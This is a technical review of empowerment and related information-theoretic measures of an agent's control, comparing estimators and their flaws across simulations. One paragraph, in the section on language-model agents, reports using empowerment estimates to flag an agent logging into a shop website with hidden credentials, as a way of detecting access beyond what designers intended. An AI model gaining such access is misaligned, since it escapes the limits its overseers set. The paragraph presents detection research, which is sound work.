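Salge and colleagues used these formulas in a simulation that paired an agent with a random, predictable or motionless neighbour. The agent always accelerates and can only steer. The neighbour starts half a metre east and half a metre north of the centre and heads towards the south-west unless it is fixed in place.

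Each of the 6,250 runs from a starting position had four turns and four outcomes (the first agent's final coordinates and the two components of its velocity). Salge and colleagues used the covariances among these eight numbers to split the outcomes into a part that varies in proportion to the turns and a remainder, which they treated as noise. They then rescaled the outcomes so that the noise was equal in all directions and applied water-filling.

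When the second agent could not affect the first, empowerment was the same everywhere. When the second agent steered randomly, empowerment dropped sharply near it where a collision was possible but not certain, because the same turns could then lead to quite different places. The drop was much smaller when the second agent was predictable or fixed. Empowerment was higher in some spots where the two agents overlapped at the start, because the bounce gave the first agent extra speed and it could partly control where that speed took it.

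Salge and colleagues then let the first agent act. At each step, it chose the turn that led to the state with the highest empowerment. From a range of starting points, most of its paths ran into the predictable agent, and only three ran into the random one.

So the agent was avoiding uncertainty rather than collisions themselves. A robot built this way might keep clear of an unpredictable toddler but drive into someone walking at a steady pace. Salge and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers who want the robot to avoid every collision can make its model predict that collisions damage its motors. They also point out that unpredictability depends on what the agent knows. Another agent's habits look like noise until the first agent has learned them, and keeping away protects the first agent's empowerment now but prevents it from learning them.

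The covariance method can also miss some of the agent's control. It treats any effect that isn't proportional to the turns as noise, including curvature in the agent's own effects, and it assumes that all actions from a given state are equally noisy. For the two switches where one leaves the person in place and the other throws her left or right, it would find no covariance between switch and position and give a capacity of zero, although the true capacity is 1 bit.

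### Estimating capacity in large systems

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. With five actions and ten steps, there are nearly ten million action sequences, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm requires the outcome probabilities for each one. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states averages over random samples of outcomes, and its running time and memory use grow with the square of the number of sequences.

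If the probabilities are unknown, one could try every action a few times and use the observed frequencies, but this again mistakes chance for control. Suppose somebody tries each switch in the dice room once. Two times in three she lands in four different places, so each switch appears to lead reliably to its own place, and the estimate is 2 bits, the same as for the switch room. Even with 100 presses per switch, the average error is about 0.08 bits. The error grows with the number of outcomes that chance produces, so it raises the estimates for noisy states the most.

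Most recent methods train a neural network instead. One kind of network, a decoder, sees the outcome and guesses the action. If q(a | s′) is the probability it gives to the action that really happened, then

I(A; S′) ≥ E[log₂ (q(a | s′) / p(a))].

The average on the right is a variational lower bound. It equals the mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are correct, and falls further below it the more wrong they are. In the dice room no decoder can beat guessing, so the bound is at most zero. For the switch that fails 10 per cent of the time, a decoder that is 90 per cent confident gets the full 0.53 bits. One that is 99 per cent confident gets only 0.32, because each unexpected failure lowers the average sharply. Noisy states therefore score too low until the decoder has learned how noisy they are. Evaluating the decoder on its training examples can instead make the score too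 high, since a large network may have memorised them.

Contrastive estimates instead give a network a state, an action and K possible outcomes, and train it to pick out the outcome that followed. Such an estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, so with 256 candidates it is at most 8 bits, however much control the agent has.

Zhao and colleagues argue that variational bounds are often biased, unstable in training and data-intensive. Their own method trains a network to estimate, for each state, the matrix that links actions to outcomes, then calculates the capacity with the Gaussian formula. But the algorithm fits only this matrix, not a separate noise level for each state, so it would give the same score to two states where actions have equal average effects but unequal noise. The second agent in Salge and colleagues' simulation created this kind of difference between states.

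*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes the decoder approach furthest. It distinguishes potential empowerment, the channel capacity, from effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of acting achieves. One policy is trained to perform many skills, while a classifier learns to predict from the outcome which skill was performed. The more skills the classifier can tell apart, the higher the estimated empowerment of the starting state. A second policy learns to reach states with high estimates. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, it unlocked seven or eight per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. It also gathered materials, made tools and fought off enemies.

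In continuous worlds with little noise and no other limits, trivial behaviour can produce unlimited mutual information. When Ji and colleagues counted all 42 dimensions of a simulated four-legged robot and its surroundings, the stricter of their two estimators gave a high score to skills that differed by tiny movements the classifier could recognise, although the robot did nothing of interest. Partly for this reason, they restrict which outcomes count in some experiments, for example to the position of a ball or the contents of the player's inventory. They also judge success by outside measures, such as the robot's distance from the ball.

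### Noise in words and pictures

For an agent built on a language model, even the description of a situation can vary at random. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested whether this variation distorts estimates of empowerment. They had a language model reword the observations in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so that the same position could be described in several ways. The wording carries no information about the agent's actions, so the true empowerment stays the same.

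Counting frequencies did badly because it treats each new sentence as a new state. Its typical error was 0.302 bits in the grid world and 0.438 in the puzzle. A contrastive estimate was off by 0.048 and 0.127 bits, about the same as when the wording was fixed. The counting error in the grid world was larger than one model's effective empowerment in a similar grid, which was 0.19 bits.

Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment, which depends on the agent as much as on its situation. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the grid offered the same moves. An agent that always did the same thing would score zero even if it had full control. In these experiments the goal changed from run to run, which gave the agent reason to vary its actions.

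One proposed use of the measure is to detect when an agent gains access to more than its designers intended. On a simulated shop website, an agent had to find a hidden username and password and log in. Typing valid details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127. The true value cannot be negative, so the second score must contain estimation error. The gap between the scores is still useful for flagging a login, but the method cannot yet measure how many bits of control the login gave.

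*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) offers a theory of why trained estimators can ignore such distractions. The theory divides the state into three parts. The agent's actions influence the first. The agent can't influence the other two, but the second affects what its actions do and the third doesn't. The paper's lay summary gives an example of the third part, a light on a maze wall that changes colour at random.

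This third part provably adds nothing to empowerment. The light's future colour carries no information about which skill the agent is carrying out. Reacting to the colour doesn't help either, because some policy that ignores it produces the same range of futures for everything that matters. At least one set of skills that maximises empowerment therefore ignores the light. Others might still respond to it, so the proof that the network's internal representation also drops the light needs the further assumption that the agent uses the simplest policy that suffices.

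In practice they didn't have to enforce simplicity. They added random numbers to the observations of a simulated maze and of a four-legged robot, and a random patch to camera images of a kitchen. When they changed one input at a time after training, the representation varied at least roughly a thousand times more with the inputs that mattered for control than with the noise. Agents that later learned ordinary tasks from these representations also earned substantially more reward than those that learned from the raw, noisy observations.

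The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, and it covers only noise that runs alongside the agent's actions without affecting their results. It doesn't cover ice on the floor, which changes where each step leads, so a good representation has to keep track of it. The random sliding still lowers the capacity, by an amount that depends on whether the agent must commit to all its steps in advance or can see where it has slid and correct the next one.

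## Acting with feedback: noise that an agent can correct

Someone tosses a coin onto a table, and another person may then turn it over or leave it. If she has to decide before the toss, she has no control over the result, because the coin ends up heads half the time whatever she decides. The capacity of the channel from her action to the final state is zero. If she can look at the coin before deciding, she can choose which side faces up, and the capacity should be 1 bit.

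Entropy and variance overstate control when chance adds to the variety of outcomes. Capacity understates control when it is calculated as if the agent can't observe what happens between actions. Klyubin and colleagues' definition does this for any horizon longer than one step, because the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance. Such a sequence is open-loop, whereas closed-loop actions respond to what happens along the way.

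An agent that maximises open-loop empowerment still observes its state after each real step. But it scores each state by imagining action sequences that are fixed in advance, so it underrates states where it would need to react to what it observes. In a deterministic world this makes no difference, because the agent can predict everything it would observe.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, point out that people walk and drive around cities quite safely, but would almost certainly have an accident if they committed to their movements in advance. Open-loop empowerment would therefore be very low on an ordinary street.

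### Options that respond to events

Gregor and colleagues replace action sequences with "options", each of which is a policy with a rule for when to stop. For example, a person following the option "go to the door" who slips on the way adjusts her steps and still gets there. They score a state s by I(Ω; S_f | s), the mutual information between the option Ω and the state S_f in which it ends.

The agent learns both the options and how often to pick each one, to maximize this score. For the coin on the table, "make it heads" and "make it tails" are two options with different results, so the score is 1 bit.

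To train the options, the agent draws one at random and follows it to the end. The reward is high if a decoder can identify the option from the final state. In one grid world, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after one in five of its steps. The agent still learned 30 options that lead it toward different parts of the grid.

A second grid world shows that open-loop empowerment can badly underestimate an agent's control. A narrow corridor leads into an open square chequered like a chessboard. On one colour the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Even a correct move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't observe its position as it moves soon loses track of which colour it is on. Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop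 empowerment for one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and the trained options led to different places inside it.

This method has two practical problems. First, the designer must fix the number of options beforehand, and with 30 options the score can't exceed log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. Second, the method discourages exploration. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar place, the decoder hasn't yet learned which option leads there, so the reward is low and the agent learns to stay away.

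Gregor and colleagues therefore propose a second version with "implicit" options, which have no labels. The decoder receives the final state along with the history up to each step, and guesses the action the agent took at that step. The reward is

Σ log [q(aₜ | history, s_f) / p(aₜ | history)],

summed over the steps, where p is the agent's own policy and q is the decoder's estimate. It is high when knowing where the agent ended up makes its actions easier to guess.

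They used this version to compare agents with and without feedback in grid worlds with random pushes. The table gives the approximate number of different states each agent could reliably reach.

| World | Steps | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

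Without noise, the agent could reach about 403 states in the largest world. Feedback therefore recovers only part of what is lost to noise, but it makes a tenfold difference.

Another experiment tested whether the implicit version ignores randomness that the agent can't influence. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one, but the environment randomly chose which picture of each digit appeared. There were 60,000² possible pairs of pictures and 100 pairs of digits. After training, the agent's score corresponded to 99.5 states, so it included almost all of the agent's control and none of the variety in handwriting.

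### A correction that brings chance back

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, found a discrepancy in the implicit version. Since it has no labels, Kwon takes the option to be the agent's whole path, including the states it passes through. The probability of a path depends partly on the agent's policy and partly on the environment's random transitions. Learning the final state changes our estimate of both, but the reward includes only the part about actions. The missing part is

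Σ log [p(next state | history, action, s_f) / p(next state | history, action)].

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 when the agent pushes it, and there is no other way into the room beyond. Once we know the agent ended up in that room, the probability that the door opened rises from 0.3 to 1, and the reward omits log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits. In a deterministic world, every transition already has probability 1, so the reward omits nothing.

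Kwon calls the missing part a bias and proposes two ways to restore it. The first is to train two models of the environment, one that is given the final state and one that isn't, and add the logarithm of their ratio to the reward. This requires knowing the number of states. The second is to add a little Gaussian noise to each state and model the result as a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions. It works if the noise is much smaller than the distance between neighbouring states.

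In three small deterministic worlds, all three versions learned to spread their final states evenly. Kwon then made the moves unreliable, so that on a line, for instance, the agent went the wrong way 30 per cent of the time. The original version settled on a lower score, while both corrected versions reached the maximum.

A larger test had 35 rooms, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of leaving the agent where it was. The original version failed to reach the distant rooms, but the Gaussian version reached all of them. Kwon then offered a reward of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other, with a small penalty for each step. The best strategy is to head for the special room, but to enter the nearest ordinary one if delays put the special room out of reach. Unlike the original, the Gaussian version learned this strategy.

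However, the corrected score no longer separates control from chance. If the option is the whole path, it determines the final state, so H(S_f | Ω, s) is zero and the mutual information reduces to H(S_f | s), the entropy of the final states. Kwon derives this and uses that entropy to measure success in the tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice is the same quantity, except that here the agent adjusts its policy to maximise it.

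An agent that chooses a policy still can't choose its path if chance determines some of the steps. In the dice room, the original reward averages 0 bits and the corrected one 4 bits, so the "bias" comes entirely from the die's randomness. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the correction would raise the score from about 6.6 bits to as much as 31.7, because it would count the random choice of pictures. This problem doesn't appear in the 35 rooms because chance only delayed the agent there.

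### Process empowerment and the Windy Bridge

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, stay closer to the original definition but let the agent react during its imagined moves. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the actions, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ the states along the way and Sₙ the final state. Process empowerment is

max I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₙ | s),

where the maximum runs over policies that can base each action on everything that has happened so far. Tiomkin and colleagues compute it with an extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

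The main example is the Windy Bridge, a grid in which a bridge three cells long connects a narrow strip on the left to a wide area on the right. There is water on both sides of the bridge, and an agent that falls in can do nothing more, so its empowerment there is zero. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 1 − α, and with probability α the wind carries the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

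Tiomkin and colleagues computed both kinds of empowerment for every cell. Open-loop empowerment was moderately high on the left, fell towards the middle of the bridge and rose again further on. Many fixed sequences that cross the bridge end in the water, because the agent can't step back to the centre after a gust. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment would therefore never start to cross. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge, so an agent following it would reach the open area.

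Without wind, the two measures had the same average over the whole grid. Both averages fell as the wind increased, but open-loop empowerment fell faster, so the gap widened. At α = 0.3, average process empowerment was 2.49 nats, or about 3.6 bits.

Two further experiments tested whether process empowerment could help an agent succeed with a plan made for simpler conditions. The agent now had a velocity, which its actions could change by one unit at a time. At each step, it moved to a random neighbouring cell with probability α. Otherwise, it either followed the plan or took the action that most increased its empowerment, and a second probability determined how often it did each.

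In the Hallway experiment, the plan was to go right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle was in the way. Following the plan alone would trap the agent a third of the time, even without noise. With a horizon of three, both kinds of empowerment guided the agent around the obstacle when there was no noise. At α = 0.2, open-loop empowerment stopped working, but process empowerment still got the agent through.

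In the Race experiment, the plan drove the agent around a circular track, but in a few places it steered the agent off the track, which ended the run. Process empowerment kept the agent going both without noise and at a noise level of α = 0.25, where open-loop empowerment failed almost completely. Tiomkin and colleagues show these results as plotted paths rather than success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable either method is.

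### A coin under glass

The formula for process empowerment includes the states along the way as well as the actions, so, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, it also includes the influence of noise in the process. A second coin shows how much difference this can make. The calculation follows directly from their published definition, though it is not theirs.

Suppose the coin lands under a sheet of glass. The person can see it but can't touch it, and it is still there, the same way up, at the second step. S₁ is the side it lands on, and S₂ is the side facing up at the end. Nothing she does affects either, so her control is zero. But S₁ determines S₂, so

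I(S₂; S₁, A₁, A₂) = H(S₂) − H(S₂ | S₁, A₁, A₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Process empowerment is a full bit, the same as for the coin she can turn over.

The problem isn't limited to coins. In any world where the current state contains everything relevant to the future, the last intermediate state and the last action are all one needs to predict the final state as well as possible. Process empowerment then becomes the maximum of

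H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | Sₙ₋₁, Aₙ).

This subtracts only the randomness of the last step, so the effects of earlier noise remain in the score. For example, suppose the wind blows a cork on a pond one metre left or right at each of four steps. The cork's final position has an entropy of 2.03 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of uncertainty from the last gust leaves a process empowerment of 1.03 bits, even though the cork has no control over where it goes.

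The wind on the bridge also moves the agent from cell to cell, so the wind itself may cause some of the gap between the two averages. Tiomkin and colleagues don't report how much. This objection applies less to the Hallway and Race results, because there we can judge the agent by where it went. Those results show that process empowerment can be a better guide than open-loop empowerment, but they don't show that it measures control correctly.

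Tiomkin and colleagues suggest a purer version that averages out the intermediate states inside the logarithm while still letting the agent respond to them. They don't use it because they have no equally convenient algorithm for it. Averaging over what happens under the agent's own policy gives the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the final state, I(Sₙ; A₁, …, Aₙ).

This version also fails on the coin under glass. Suppose the person looks at the coin and raises her left hand for heads and her right hand for tails. Her second action reveals exactly how the coin lies, so I(S₂; A₁, A₂) is 1 bit. Maximising over policies will select this one. The same problem arises with the disconnected switch that someone moves to match the lamp. Open-loop empowerment avoids it because the agent can't copy what it hasn't seen, but for the same reason the agent can't correct for noise.

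### Directed information

The solution is to count only the information that flows from actions to later states. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace this idea to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s began to study communication that runs in both directions, and applied his theory to the behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave the present definition in 1990. For actions A and states S, directed information is

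I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how much knowing the actions up to step t reduces uncertainty about the state at step t when the earlier states are already known.

For the coin under glass, the first term is zero because no action affects the toss. The second is also zero because anyone who saw how the coin landed already knows how it lies at the end. The total is zero even if the person copies the coin with her hands.

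One can also write directed information as a difference of entropies,

I(A → S) = H(S) − H(S‖A), with H(S‖A) = Σₜ H(Sₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁).

The second quantity, the causally conditioned entropy H(S‖A), is the uncertainty that remains after predicting each state from the earlier states and the actions taken up to that point. The ordinary conditional entropy H(S | A) also uses later actions. When the person copies the coin, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0, because her raised hand shows how the coin landed. But she raised it after the toss, so H(S‖A) is still 1 bit, and the directed information is 1 − 1 = 0.

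Massey also proved that ordinary mutual information is the sum of the flows in the two directions:

I(A; S) = I(A → S) + Σₜ I(S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

The last sum is the information that flows from earlier states to later actions. For the copied coin, this sum contains all of the mutual information. Tsur and colleagues give a longer example in which one sequence repeats another with a delay of one step. If an agent repeats each coin toss in its next action, then after ten steps the mutual information is 9 bits and the directed information from actions to tosses is zero. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, no information flows from states to actions, so the two measures are equal.

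*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives another example of how feedback can mislead. Suppose a person hopes for either heads or tails, watches a toss she can't influence, and nods if she gets her wish. Her wish and the toss are independent, but they become dependent given her action, because an observer who sees her nod can work out her wish from the coin. The paper therefore uses directed information in its proofs relating a person's goals to her empowerment.

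According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy redefined empowerment in 2011 as directed information from an agent's actions to its later observations. Abel and colleagues consider this the right starting point because it covers agents that respond to their environment. *Goal Revelation* uses the maximum over all policies that respond to the past, with the full sequence of states as the outcome. This maximum is at least the open-loop empowerment and at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions.

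Because directed information uses the whole series of states, it can be positive even when the agent can't choose the outcome. Suppose the person with the coin wears a blindfold and decides at random whether to turn it over. Anyone who saw both the toss and the final result could tell what she did, so the directed information is 1 bit, but she can't choose which side ends up on top. The table gives the values under the published definitions for her situation with and without the blindfold, and for the coin under glass. Each entry is the maximum over the policies available to her, in bits.

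| Measure | Coin on table, blindfolded | Coin on table, able to look | Coin under glass, able to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity over closed-loop options | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Directed information to all states | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the capacity over closed-loop options matches her ability to choose the final side. She picks the option before the toss, so her choice can't depend on how the coin lands, but the option can include looking at the coin before she acts. Directed information measures whether her actions make a difference at some point, even if it doesn't last. If a lamp switches off after every step, an agent that can light it or leave it dark at each step has 10 bits of directed information over ten steps, although the lamp is always off at the end. Those 10 bits should count only if the light was useful while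 it was on.

Directed information is easier to maximise, however. Tsur and colleagues note that maximising it is a convex optimisation problem when the numbers of actions and states are finite, so a search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. But with two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 fixed action sequences and 2¹⁰²³ plans that specify an action for every possible history of observations. A search over closed-loop options has to choose among these plans or approximate them, as Gregor and colleagues do with their trained policies. Directed information is also difficult to estimate from data, because each term can depend on the entire history.

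## Causal entropy: one name for several quantities, and which of them remove chance

In directed information, "causal" means that later actions cannot count as evidence about earlier states. Other researchers have attached the word to quite different entropies, and some of these count chance as readily as entropic choice does. The best known is the causal path entropy of Wissner-Gross and Freer. For paths of duration τ from the present state x(0), it is

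S_c = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | x(0)) ln Pr(path | x(0)).

The integral runs over all possible paths, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. "Causal" here means only that the paths start from the present state. The causal entropic force is

F = T_c ∇S_c,

so it points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and T_c sets its strength.

Besides the particle in a box, the pole and the tool puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a test of cooperation. Two discs in separate compartments could bring a third within reach only by pulling both ends of a string at the same time. Each disc followed its own force, and the two lined up and pulled together. In all four simulations, the behaviour appeared only if the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through half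 a circle.

### What stands for action and what stands for noise

The formula contains no actions. To make more than one future possible, Wissner-Gross and Freer connect the system to a heat bath, which gives it random kicks. The kicks act only on the parts that the force can push, for example the cart but not the pole. The force is then an average of the possible first kicks, weighted by the diversity of the paths that follow them. So the kicks sample what the agent could do, as the random actions do in Du and colleagues' rollouts.

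Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, applied the force to up to 800 simulated agents. Random kicks affect the agents' imagined paths but not their real motion. As the imagined paths grew longer, the agents went from random positions to short chains, then a labyrinth, and finally a pattern of cells. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) replaces the kicks with decisions. In its model, a group faces a branching tree of options, and path entropy is highest when the members spread out so that every path to the last level is equally likely.

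But the formula itself also includes randomness that doesn't stand for actions. Wissner-Gross and Freer calculate the probability of a path by summing over everything the environment might do, so a die contributes to path entropy just as a kick does. If the person in the two imaginary rooms presses switches at random, the path entropy of one press is 2 bits in the switch room and 4 bits in the dice room, which equals her entropic choice in each room. If the system and its environment are both deterministic, only one path is possible and the force is zero, even though an agent in such a world could have complete control.

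Tiomkin and colleagues describe a "kicked" version that removes chance. It uses the largest possible mutual information between the agent's first action and the path that follows, which excludes variation that the action doesn't account for. The switch room scores 2 bits and the dice room 0. In a simulation, an agent using this version swung a pendulum upright in about 10 seconds, compared with about 13 for ordinary empowerment.

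### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the original force should be zero in Wissner-Gross and Freer's own examples. Suppose that time moves in steps and the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a path is then the product of its one-step probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the entropy of a path of T steps is

S(x₀) = Σ E[s(xₜ)], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1,

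where s(x) is the entropy of the next state when the current state is x.

Now suppose that at each step the system moves according to some fixed rule and then receives Gaussian noise. The rule determines where the distribution of the next state is centred, and the noise determines how wide it is. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width. In one dimension, with noise of variance ν, it is

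s = ½ log₂(2πeν).

If ν is the same in every state, so is s. The path entropy is then T times s wherever the system starts, so it has no gradient and there is no force.

This is surprising, because an upright pole seems to have much more varied futures than a hanging one. In a simplified model, an upright pole doubles its displacement at each step, a hanging pole halves it, and each then receives a random kick with a variance of 1. After five steps, the variance of the displacement is 341 for the upright pole and 1.33 for the hanging one, so the entropy of the final displacement is 4 bits higher for the upright pole. Yet the path entropy is 10.2 bits for both, because once the displacement at one step is known, only the random kick makes the next one uncertain.

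Kappen's argument therefore doesn't affect measures based on the final state, such as entropic choice or the variance proxy. It is awkward for path entropy, because in the setting that Kappen analyses, only differences in noise between states can produce a force, and that force pushes the system towards the noisier states. Doubling the size of the kicks, for instance, adds 1 bit of path entropy per step.

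Kappen also asks whether continuous time, walls or hidden variables could produce a force after all. In continuous time, the path entropy diverges as the steps get shorter. One can use a relative entropy instead, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise but moves by a different rule. This quantity does depend on the starting state, so its gradient could supply a force. But the force depends on which reference system is chosen, and Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

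If the walls absorbed the particle, path entropy would depend on where the particle starts, and the behaviour would come entirely from the walls. But in the published examples the particle bounces off elastically, and Kappen argues that a bounce mirrors the path and leaves its entropy unchanged. This is plausible as long as the path records speed as well as position, as it does in Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, because a particle that has bounced off a wall is then generally moving differently from one that reached the same point directly. If the path recorded only positions, the two would look the same. A particle resting against the wall would lose 1 bit of entropy in its first step, because every kick into the wall would have the same result as some kick away from it. This loss would produce a force away from the wall.

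If some variables are hidden, the visible part of the system no longer has the Markov property and the sum doesn't apply. Kappen accepts that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. But Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure the diversity of paths over all the system's degrees of freedom, so there are probably few or no hidden variables.

They do not appear to have published a reply. Simulations may still work because of the shortcuts people use to compute the force. Hornischer and colleagues approximate the probability of each path by how widely its points spread around their average position, and push the agent in the direction of first kicks that lead to widely spread paths. This is closer to the variance proxy than to path entropy, so Kappen's argument doesn't rule out a force. Hornischer and colleagues don't discuss the objection.

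### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, also add up entropies one step at a time, but they include the agent's actions in the path. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to use as much of the space of possible actions and states as it can over the long run. It maximises

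E Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)],

where γ is a discount factor. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own actions are. The second measures how uncertain the next state is after the agent has acted, which is environmental randomness. Food and safety matter to such an agent only because they let it keep moving. Kappen's result doesn't carry over, because the number of available actions can differ between states. A dead agent, for instance, has only one action, which is to stay where it is.

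Chance has its own weight, β, so a designer can remove it from the score by setting β to 0. The table shows the effect for a single press, with α = 1 and scores in bits. It includes a third room with four switches that all lead to the same place.

| | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dice room | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Room with a single exit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

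With β = 1, the die's randomness counts in full, and the dice room scores much higher. With β = 0, the die adds nothing to the score, but switches that do nothing still count as much as switches that work. Adding four more dummy switches to the dice room would raise its score to 3 bits.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment, since the agent would then prefer predictable transitions. A negative β ranks the switch room above the dice room, but no value of β can separate the switch room from the room with a single exit, because neither leaves anything to chance. Empowerment separates them because it subtracts the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the outcome, as is clear when mutual information is also written as H(A) − H(A | S′). In the room with a single exit, seeing where the person ends up doesn't help identify which switch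 she pressed, so the subtraction removes both bits.

In one experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms with food in each. They made one room noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Raising β made the agent spend more time in the noisy room. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food.

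A second experiment used a cart and pole on a track where pushes sometimes failed on the right half. An agent with β = 0 spent less time on that half the more often its pushes failed, even though its score contains no preference for control. A failed push could let the pole lean too far or the cart hit the end of the track, which ended the run and left the agent with no more choice of action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, likewise argues that the apparently purposeful behaviour of these agents depends on a survival instinct built into the model. Where noise is harmless, as in the dice room, an agent with β = 0 has no reason to avoid it.

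An experiment with a pet also shows the effect of β. The agent could open or close a fence, while the pet wandered at random on whichever side it was on. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, the agent almost always left it open, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. But to the agent, the pet's wandering is environmental randomness, and the formula would reward releasing a balloon into the wind for the same reason.

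*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to worlds that the agent can't fully observe, and sets β to 0 in its simulations. The agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two corners, and had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. It travelled back and forth between the two sources, while an agent that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one.

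### Maximum causal entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues build on literature that includes Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis on the principle of maximum causal entropy, a way to model someone's behaviour from incomplete evidence. Among the policies that fit the observed behaviour, the modeller chooses the one with the highest causally conditioned entropy of actions given states, because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the evidence. The principle has little to do with causal path entropy, despite the similar name. Here "causal" means that each action may depend on past and present states but not on future ones.

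Suppose an observer knows that the person in the switch room ends up at place 3 on 70 per cent of her visits. The principle then gives switch 3 a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, a policy with an entropy of 1.36 bits. In the dice room, the observer can't infer which switch she pressed from where she arrives, so the principle gives all four switches equal probability, for an entropy of 2 bits. This figure doesn't include the die's randomness. It is higher than in the switch room only because the observer can learn so little about her choices, which make no difference in the dice room.

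### Setting the action from outside

None of these entropies measures what would happen if someone intervened to set the action. Suppose it rains on half of all days, people carry umbrellas exactly when it rains, and the street is wet exactly when it rains. Umbrellas then perfectly predict whether the street is wet, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit, as high as for a lamp with a working switch, although nobody can wet the street by carrying an umbrella. The rain is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither affects the other.

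Now let a coin toss decide each morning whether people carry umbrellas, whatever the weather.

| Who decides about umbrellas | Street wet on days with umbrellas | Street wet on days without | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by looking at the weather | Always | Never | 1 bit |
| A coin toss | Half the time | Half the time | 0 bits |

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, turn this idea into a measure. They write do(A = a) for an intervention that sets A to the value a and cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. Interventional causal entropy (in their own terms, just "causal entropy") is the average uncertainty about an outcome Y that remains after such an intervention:

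H_c(Y | do(A ~ A′)) = Σ p(A′ = a) H(Y | do(A = a)).

Here A′ is the intervention protocol, which fixes how often to set each value. Causal information gain is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

I_c(Y | do(A ~ A′)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(A ~ A′)).

For umbrellas and the street, H(Y) is 1 bit and H_c is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

The paper's example is an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the temperature and on advertising. Warm weather also makes more people wear shorts. Wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales and advertising has 0.41, so someone who went by mutual information would try to raise sales through shorts rather than advertising. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and still 0.41 bits for advertising.

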